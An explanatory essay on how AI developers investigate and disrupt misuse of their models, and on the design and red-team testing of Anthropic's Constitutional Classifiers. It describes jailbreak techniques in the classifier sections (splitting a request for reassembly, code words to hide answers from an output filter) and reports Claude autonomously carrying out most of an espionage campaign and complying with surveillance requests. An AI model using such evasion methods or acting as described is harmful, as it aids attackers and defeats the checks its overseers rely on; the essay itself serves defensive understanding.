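A ban removes one account, but a spy agency or a fraud ring may run dozens. Developers therefore employ investigators to work out which accounts belong together, who is behind them and what they are doing. AI companies adopted this practice, called threat intelligence, from cybersecurity. OpenAI has published its findings since February 2024, and Google and Anthropic have published theirs since early 2025.

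### From a first lead to a new detection rule

*Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's overview of its team's work, divides an investigation into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, gives examples of each step.

An investigation may start with a tip from another developer. OpenAI noticed that someone it had already acted against was using its platform again, and told Anthropic. Anthropic then found a Claude account producing Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50, written to look like spontaneous public opinion. Other investigations start with Anthropic's own filters. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application about altering a virus. Staff investigated further because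 the work was planned at a military research institute, and discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude.

Investigators look for details that several accounts or websites share. In one case, about 70 news websites that appeared independent all ran on the same infrastructure, which Anthropic traced to a single Claude account and a French advertising agency. One shared detail is often not enough to link them. Two Chinese surveillance operations used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a user's location, but many unrelated customers can share an exit point.

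Attribution means naming the person or organisation responsible. This is sometimes easy because operators reveal details about themselves. The people behind three Iranian propaganda accounts concealed their location from Anthropic but repeatedly mentioned their institutions and job titles to Claude, and Anthropic checked these details against public sources. Anthropic is less sure in other cases, and had only "low confidence" that a person recruiting informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria was a contractor for Chinese state security. A company can also ban an account without knowing who owns it, as Anthropic did with someone who was drafting specifications for a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon.

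Anthropic tries to ban all of an operation's accounts together. It also sends domain names, social media handles and other identifying details to companies that can act on the parts of the operation outside Claude. Its staff then write a detection rule based on the activity's distinctive features. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts, but their software always requested 15 headlines, three fake news stories and 15 image descriptions. A rule based on this pattern could find further accounts, at least until the operator changes the numbers.

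### What OpenAI and Google found

OpenAI published its first report with Microsoft's help in February 2024. OpenAI said that five hacking groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used its models to translate text, look up public information and fix code. It judged that GPT-4 gave the groups little they could not get from existing tools. In May 2024, it reported on five influence operations. None scored above two on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads across platforms and to real audiences.

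By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. It found that attackers were mostly using AI to speed up their existing methods, and were not gaining new abilities from its models.

This is only partly reassuring, because a criminal can do much more harm by using an old method on a larger scale. In one case of romance fraud, Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on its dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per person. The apps also employed real people for video calls, which Claude could not make.

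Google reached much the same conclusion as OpenAI in its January 2025 report on its Gemini chatbot. Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used Gemini, mostly for help with research, coding and translation. Iranian groups were the heaviest users. In November 2025, Google also described malware that queries a language model while running. One experimental program prompted Gemini to rewrite the program's code. Another, which Google attributed to Russian military hackers targeting Ukraine, used an openly published model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a case would not appear in OpenAI's or Anthropic's account logs, but Google's security researchers could find it because they study malware from outside Google's own services.

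As of September 2026, Anthropic still considered the attacks familiar, since they relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices. But it thought AI had reduced the work involved so much that individuals could now run campaigns that once needed a team. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre took a similar view in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), judging AI unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

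### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Most threat reports describe a few cases in detail. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) instead gives figures for 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It leaves out other accounts banned for hacking because Anthropic lacked enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Staff matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

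Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means moving between computers inside a network the attacker has already entered. Over the year, attackers used AI less for phishing and more for work inside a victim's systems, such as finding out which user accounts exist.

Anthropic also gave each attacker a risk score. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Chance is unlikely to explain this 23-point rise. If the accounts were split evenly between the two periods, random variation would rarely produce a gap of more than about seven percentage points.

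The way Anthropic chose the accounts could explain more of the rise. Suppose it had enough detail on 400 accounts in each period, and 132 of them (33%) were medium risk or higher. If its staff then stopped documenting 164 of the 268 low-risk accounts in the second period because they were busy with serious cases, the share would rise to 56% with no increase in the number of medium- or higher-risk accounts. Anthropic does not report such a change, but it also does not give the number of accounts in each period or say how many it left out.

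The Claude models improved during the year, so the same person could have attempted harder tasks by the end of it. The rise, even if real, therefore does not show that more skilled people were using Claude. Anthropic interprets the figures similarly, as consistent with AI making attackers more dangerous.

The study also gives investigators reason to rely less on the range of techniques an attacker uses, which they have often treated as a sign of skill. The least skilled people in the study used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The gap was probably small because Claude supplied much of the knowledge. Anthropic found it more useful to look at whether an attacker had built software that let the model carry out several stages of an attack with little human input.

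The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, which the most capable attackers may avoid for that reason. The firm therefore thinks Anthropic's data probably understates what these attackers are doing.

### Two hacking campaigns

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed its best-known case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack roughly 30 organisations. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Claude did most of the work, including stealing passwords and making tactical decisions, and people stepped in only at a few important moments. The group used 30 techniques, comparable to many medium-risk attackers in the 832-account study, but Anthropic gave the campaign the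 maximum risk score of 100 because of Claude's autonomy.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. It gave no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group had been using Claude by then.

The September 2026 report covers a spring 2026 campaign in which one French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, news organisations and think tanks. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. Anthropic does not say when in that month it noticed, so the campaign could have gone undetected for up to a month.

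In that time, the activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of database files, including details of party donors and records about minors. The activist also built a dark web search engine where anyone could look up, by name, people affiliated with a political movement. A ban can stop such a person from using Claude but cannot recover the stolen records.

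Some attacks are over much sooner. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen login token to full control of one victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Investigators could hardly have stopped that attack in time, but they can limit the number of later victims. They had a clear opportunity to do so in the ShinyHunters cases, because the attackers used one stolen API key for roughly three weeks.

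### What the published cases can prove

Companies can publish only the cases they detect, and they choose which of those to write about. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. Like OpenAI's 2022 review of GPT-3, these cases are better evidence of the kinds of misuse than of how common each is. They also can't show whether misuse is growing, and neither can OpenAI's total of 40 networks, which depends on how many investigators the company employs and what they look for.

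Operations that nobody detected are missing as well. A very careful attacker, for instance, would not appear in the 832-account study at all.

A lack of cases can also be misleading. Only one of the cases in Anthropic's September report involved its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and that was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Strong safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable 5 was released only in June 2026, well into the period the report covers, and Anthropic may have missed attackers who did get help from it.

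Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's claims. It published the names of websites and social media accounts used in influence operations, so other researchers can examine their posts. Its findings on one surveillance company match a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories. The hacking cases are harder to check because Anthropic does not name most of the victims. Its accusations against Chinese AI companies also call for some caution because they are its competitors.

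Success is easier to judge for influence operations than for most other misuse, but the measure is still rough. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases on the Breakout Scale. It put one in category one, three in category two, three in category three, and one in category four, a Russian operation in the Central African Republic that had a radio station. The scale partly counts platforms, so a campaign can reach category three by appearing on several of them even if hardly anyone pays attention. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in category three although it found no evidence of a wider audience.

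The reports include some embarrassing details, which counts in their favour. Anthropic admits that in one Chinese surveillance case Claude complied "across many sessions without intervention", and that its safeguards did not block many requests from Iranian units building surveillance software.

### Moving to other models and other people's accounts

Bans would be much more effective if the people behind the accounts had nowhere else to go. Anthropic describes several groups that did.

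| Operation | What Anthropic did | What happened next, or what the operators still had |
|---|---|---|
| Platform giving life scientists covert access | Banned its accounts and worked with partners to take down its relay networks | Regained access within days, and sent sensitive requests to more permissive models |
| Alibaba's use of Claude's answers to train its own models | Banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts | Moved to a second pool of accounts |
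| Phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service | Banned the developer's account | The system kept running, because it used models on local computers |
| Guided-weapons work in Yemen | Banned the linked accounts | The group had already built simulation tools that did not need Claude |

Banned attackers still lose time when they move to another model. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who saves 80 hours a month with Claude and would save 60 with a weaker model loses 20 hours a month to a ban, plus the time needed to switch. In a real case, a researcher planning work on dangerous bird flu strains used only Anthropic's weakest class of models, because stricter filters protected the better ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got much less help as a result. The benefit of a ban shrinks as the alternatives improve, and disappears if the attacker can find an equally good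 model with weaker safeguards.

In July 2026, many hackers still preferred leading commercial models such as Claude and ChatGPT because, one expert told Axios, open models required more technical skill and computing power (*AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, 2026). Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (22 September 2026) reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

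On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It blamed widely available hacking frameworks, which are programs that direct an AI model through an attack, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency did not publish a count or say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access. It said that the attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses, that the frameworks were noisy and therefore easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

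OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigators cannot reach someone who runs an open model on their own computer, but they have a chance of noticing someone who buys resold access, because that person is still using the developer's system, though under another customer's name. Buyers also risk being cheated. Anthropic found a group that advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly gave its customers a different model and stole their login details.

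A company that bans people aggressively may lose the chance to watch some of them, which is how investigators learn about new methods of attack. But leaving a known attacker on the system to learn more would mean helping with the attack. It makes more sense to ban the accounts and pass the details to other companies, as Anthropic did when it found people using several companies' models.

### Why some misuse is visible only in stored conversations

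Investigators need records to link accounts or recognise a campaign. Many businesses, however, have bought access on zero-data-retention terms, under which the developer analyses prompts and answers as they pass through and then discards them. A filter can still check each request, but investigators cannot compare it with earlier ones.

In August 2026, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of a hypothetical user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then later asks about remote access or what security tools can detect (Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026)). Each question could come from someone defending the company, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

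A hypothetical example shows how much it helps to examine many requests from an account together. Suppose a faint sign of hacking appears in 10% of an attacker's requests and 2% of an ordinary customer's. A filter that blocks every request with the sign would miss 90% of the attacker's requests and wrongly block 2% of the ordinary customer's. If the company instead stored 100 requests from each account and flagged accounts with ten or more requests showing the sign, it would flag about 55% of attackers and only about one in 29,000 ordinary customers, assuming the signs occur independently.

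In practice the signs are not independent. A professional security tester who asks about hacking all day would easily pass the threshold of ten. Stored data is therefore much better at separating attackers from typical customers than from people who do similar work legitimately.

Anthropic introduced a storage requirement with Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days for Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but organisations with zero-retention agreements had to accept storage to use these models. Anthropic gives two main reasons. Attackers may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will work, and espionage or extortion campaigns may become recognisable only across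 many requests.

By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags something, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

Thirty days of stored data would cover most or all of the French-speaking activist's campaign and the three weeks in which attackers used one stolen key. It may be too short for a slower project, such as the months of questions OpenAI imagines someone asking while trying to make a biological weapon. Flagging such a project early would help, because Anthropic can keep flagged data for longer. Investigators can also search the stored data for problems that no filter has caught. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found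 about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses.

### Customers' objections and Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, the company said the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it, but was essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

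Customers objected, although many accepted the security argument. Banks, law firms and drug companies have rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic reviewers are usually not authorised. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Competition added to the pressure on 19 August, when OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect misuse across conversations without giving OpenAI access to them.

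Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, after working on it with more than 100 customers. Willing (2026) described this as backing away from the retention rule, in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The new system still stores data, but the data can now stay in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as hacking, biological weapons work or stolen credentials. The system entered public beta on 24 November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). The June rule still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use the most capable models (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*).

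| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's cloud account | On the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| Who receives a warning | Anthropic | The customer | OpenAI, as a narrowly defined signal |
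| Who can read flagged conversations | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | Not OpenAI |

The new arrangement suits an honest company when an employee misuses Claude or someone steals its API key. The company's security staff know what its people are supposed to be working on, so they may judge a flag better than Anthropic could. But the company has to employ enough of them to handle the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes.

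A dishonest customer could exploit the system, because its warnings would go to the people responsible for the misuse. Anthropic restricts the system to eligible organisations, so preventing this depends largely on how carefully it checks them. The September report gives two examples of why these checks matter. The Chinese AI company MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious link to itself to resell access to American models, and the life scientists' platform kept reaching Claude through partners with zero-retention terms.

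Separate storage could also make it harder to link victims of the same attacker. The French-speaking activist used keys stolen from other people, and a group like ShinyHunters may hold keys from several companies at once. Each company would see only its own part of the activity. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement whether its software can compare signals between customers. OpenAI's design makes such comparisons easier because OpenAI itself receives the signals, though a narrow signal may lack the detail to show that the same person or group was behind two incidents.

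While preparing the new system, Anthropic gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. From September until those customers adopt the new system, Anthropic has no stored conversations from them to search for the kind of slow, scattered misuse that led it to introduce the rule.

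## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Investigators who search stored conversations usually find misuse after the model has answered. Anthropic also runs filters, which it calls Constitutional Classifiers, that can cut off an answer while Claude is still writing it. Anthropic described the first version in February 2025, began using classifiers of this type with Claude Opus 4 that May, and in January 2026 described a version that needs much less computing power. The deployed classifiers block what Anthropic calls "a narrow class" of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

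Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, each of which works across a whole class of prohibited requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, explain why these are worse than a jailbreak that gets one question answered. A novice trying to make a weapon needs correct answers to many questions and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In the paper's simplified model, the novice must complete every step of a project and has a 95% chance at each step with help from an unguarded model. The classifiers leave the novice with only half the usual detail at 40% of the steps, where the chance drops to 50%. The average chance per step is then

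0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%.

This makes the novice about eight times less likely to finish a ten-step project and about 36,000 times less likely to finish a 50-step one. Real attackers can ask again or repeat a failed step, so the true reduction would be much smaller, and a universal jailbreak would remove it.

### How the first version worked

Anthropic starts with written rules, the "constitution", which describe prohibited and permitted content. The published rules for chemical weapons prohibit help with producing the most dangerous agents or getting around export controls. They permit high-school chemistry and explanations of common medicines. The permitted list also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is not meant to catch them.

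A version of Claude that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers for each category. Other software removes accidental refusals, translates and paraphrases the examples, and rewrites some of them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to collect real requests for weapons, and it can cover a new threat by adding a rule and generating more examples. In one comparison, adding examples of permitted content improved the classifiers' detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because it taught them the boundary between permitted and prohibited content more precisely.

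Anthropic uses the examples to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's request. It also blocks attempts to agree on a code with Claude, since a coded answer might get past the output classifier. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer stops.

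The user may already have read something dangerous by the time the classifier stops an answer. Sharma and colleagues checked this on answers to 10,000 attacks, cutting each blocked answer where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, the visible part was already harmful.

### The tests of early 2025

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, which had to produce detailed answers to ten prohibited questions. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (plausible range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

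Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic's goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. The detailed results partly support him. Nine reports met the half-detail standard on more than six of the ten questions. But Sharma and colleagues found that many high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked. The automated grader gave points for each expected detail, so participants could raise their scores by getting Claude to write at great length.

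The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Its resistance to attack is therefore little evidence of how robust a version acceptable to customers would be.

Anthropic built a more practical version from smaller models, with a longer list of permitted topics, and limited it to chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post by Anthropic, reports a test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and required 23.7% more computing. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. That is about 19 more refusals, few enough that chance could explain the difference.

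The classifiers wrongly block chemists much more often than the average user. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in a much harder, graduate-level test. Of 1,000 real chatbot conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% that Claude would otherwise have answered. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, and they expect the problem to shrink as models improve. The problem remained in 2026. Anthropic said in a post about Claude Fable 5 that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research because it passed dual-use questions to a less capable model.

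Anthropic then ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which participants tried to make a guarded version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

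Anthropic's headline figure of 339 participants includes only people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried. The winners were 1.2% of the 339 and 0.03% of everyone who tried, but neither percentage matters much for security, because one person who finds a universal jailbreak can share it with everyone else.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to try the answer out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed any weakness it found.

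### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. One scatters pieces of a prohibited request through harmless-looking material and has the model reassemble them. The other gets the model to disguise its answer, for example with code words, so that it looks harmless to a classifier that checks the answer without the question.

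Outside testers found some of these weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, found several universal jailbreaks. One jailbreak led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of just blocking that attack. The testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including unguarded models to practise on and direct access to the classifiers' scores.

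Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to harmless graduate-level science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. A would-be weapon maker using either would get many wrong answers. But the gap between the two results suggests that attackers might find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

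Anthropic's solution was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Code words are much easier to recognise alongside the question that introduces them. The new classifier needed about 50% more computation than the old pair, because a larger model had to check every answer as Claude wrote it.

### Checking in two stages

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a compute-intensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Anthropic added a lighter classifier that checks every conversation first and passes on only those that look suspicious. The compute-intensive classifier then decides whether to block. The first stage can tolerate many false positives, because a wrong flag there uses some extra computation but does not cause a refusal.

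If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂ and the first passes on a share *p* of exchanges, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂.

In Anthropic's first two-stage system, the small model cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives an average cost of 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of running the large model on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Even with *p* at zero, the cost would have fallen only to 0.33, so Anthropic needed a much cheaper first stage to save substantially more.

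As with the two classifiers in ChatGPT agent, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags, so it cannot catch attacks that the first stage misses. Anthropic therefore set the first stage to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own test data.

### The linear probe

The cheaper first stage uses calculations that Claude has already made. As a language model processes text, it produces large sets of numbers called activations, which carry information about the text and help determine the next token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

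*z* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*.

Here the *a*s are the activations at one token, the *w*s are weights learned in training, and *b* is a constant that is also learned. A standard formula converts the score *z* into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)).

A score of 0 means 50%, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −1 means 27%.

The probe needs almost no extra computation. Cunningham and colleagues use Google's open model Gemma 3 as an example. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 operations per token, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

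A single odd word can produce a high score, so during training the researchers averaged *z* over 16 tokens. In use, the system keeps a running average, which requires less memory. Each training example also has only one label for the whole exchange. A dangerous answer and a harmless one may begin with the same polite sentence, and simple training would push the probe to rate that sentence as 50% harmful. To avoid this, the researchers gave more weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores. If two tokens score 2 and −4, for instance, the first gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless and react when the dangerous part begins. Removing either the averaging or the weighting made the probe perform worse.

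When the probe's score is high enough, the system sends the exchange to the second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

These are *z* scores, before conversion to probabilities. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65, or a probability of about 66%. The system blocks the answer if the final score is above a threshold, which the paper does not give. The classifier can therefore offset a high probe score, but only if its own score is well below zero.

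Combining the probe with an outside classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe's ratings agreed less with an outside classifier's than two outside classifiers' ratings agreed with each other. Each can therefore catch some attacks the other misses, as defence in depth requires. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, but the second stage can correct some of those errors.

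To see how much a probe could save, suppose it costs 0.01 per exchange, the second classifier costs 1, and the probe passes on 5.5% of traffic. The average cost is

0.01 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.065,

or about 15 times less than running the second classifier on everything. The costs are invented, but 5.5% is the share that Anthropic's probe actually passed on. The saving depends on the customers. At a chemistry company where the probe passed on half of all exchanges, the average cost would be 0.51, and the system would be only about twice as cheap.

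Cunningham and colleagues report a larger reduction in compute, about 40-fold, but they compare against the original exchange classifier, which ran on an older model. Replacing that model and improving the software had already cut compute about threefold. Combined with the 15-fold reduction, that gives 45-fold, so the published figure is plausible. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first version on an earlier model.

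### The published results

Anthropic again paid outsiders to attack each system, this time with eight questions and prizes of up to $35,000. It counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if the attack got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live traffic flagged | Computing cost (first row = 100) |
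|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence that the final system costs less to run is much stronger than the evidence that it protects better. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate of any system tested, but a count that small can easily vary by chance. If the final system had been as weak as the original, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time. If it had been as weak as the two-stage system without a probe, they would have done so about half the time.

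The tests also differed in which Claude model the system guarded, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and raised the rewards partway through. The number of attempts is a poor measure of effort, too. Red-teamers made about 114 attempts an hour over an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, so many attempts were probably slight variations sent by a program. Sending more variations would lower the vulnerability rate without making the system safer.

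Anthropic says that no red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at the half-detail standard. The one high-risk vulnerability must therefore have worked on six or seven questions. Elsewhere, the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of questions, and this attack would arguably meet that definition. The person who found it needed 30 hours.

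No participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the earlier two-stage system without a probe. But Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The absence of a universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours of testing is therefore encouraging, but other testers may still find one.

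Automated attacks may soon make hours of human red-teaming a poor measure of a classifier's robustness. In October 2026, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with people who had attacked its biological weapons classifiers in bounty programmes between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find weaknesses before release, but attackers may eventually build one too.

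### What the 0.05% flag rate means

For a month from 1 December 2025, Anthropic ran the final system in the background on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the paper, the system flagged 0.05% of all queries, rightly or wrongly, and would have refused them. Anthropic's blog post instead describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", which would make it a false-positive rate.

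At a flag rate of 0.05%, the system would flag 500 of every million queries. If 100 of those were real attempts to get help with weapons, the other 400 would be harmless, for a false-positive rate of about 0.04%. If 450 were real, the false-positive rate would be only 0.005%. To estimate the false-positive rate, Anthropic would have to review a sample of the flagged queries, and it has not published the results of any such review.

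The flag rate implies at most 500 wrong flags in a million queries, so the average harmless query has no more than about a 0.05% chance of being refused. The risk for a toxicologist could be many times higher. The flag rate also doesn't measure recall, since a system that flagged 500 in a million queries at random would have the same rate.

In its blog post, Anthropic also describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. That comparison is generous, because the 0.38% figure was the increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations in early 2025, not a share of all live queries. The 2026 paper's baseline, which used separate classifiers, flagged 0.073% of live traffic, and the drop from that is about a third. The two systems in between flagged less than the final one does, so adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needs but probably didn't make it less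 likely to refuse.

### Subjects, rules and switched-off filters

The classifiers detect only the subjects their rules cover. The chemical weapons version would not block a request for ransomware, because its rules list ransomware as permitted content for that classifier. Anthropic can write rules for other subjects, but broader rules tend to cause more refusals. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with rules covering all four kinds of weapon, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, compared with the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone. Later versions greatly reduced refusals while still covering all four, but each added subject requires another difficult distinction between permitted and prohibited content.

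If the people who write the rules overlook a route to a weapon, they will also leave it out of the training examples and probably out of the tests. The classifiers may still recognise it because it resembles other prohibited topics, but a good test result would not show whether they do. Anthropic consults outside experts to find such gaps.

Anthropic exempts some users from the classifiers. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions one large life-science company with up to 10,000 exemptions and a few hundred other exempt users. It also describes a version of Claude for people with US security clearances that does not require the classifiers. Exemptions are a sensible way to serve specialists whom the classifiers would hinder, but each one adds an account that attackers could steal to avoid the classifiers.

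A good classifier can also fail because of a mistake in the software around it. During the 2025 prototype test, a bug let participants see up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In a far larger failure, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the logging of flagged exchanges, so nobody noticed for eleven months.

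Anthropic later had a Claude model search the 133 million exchanges for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere. The 0.05% flag rate and the red-teaming results apply only to traffic that passes through the classifiers.

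### Who tests the classifiers

Anthropic chose the questions, grading method and prizes for all of the bounty tests described here, and published the results. It has some interest in the tests going well, although it reported the successful attacks and the failure on its contractor platforms. The two government institutes and FAR.AI, which had also tested ChatGPT agent, attacked various versions of the system. But Cunningham and colleagues do not give separate results for these outside tests, and an outsider would need Anthropic's cooperation to check the final system's recall.

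The classifiers' record since launch provides some evidence beyond planned tests. In the February report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its deployed classifiers since May 2025, even though it was paying contractors to search the dark web for them. It had earlier predicted that highly effective ones might be available on as many as one day in five. Many other AI models have well-known universal jailbreaks, so this record is a real achievement. However, people with a working jailbreak for weapons research have good reason to keep quiet about it. Anthropic also admitted it had taken longer than it hoped to fix the jailbreaks its own testers found.

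### Images and long agent tasks

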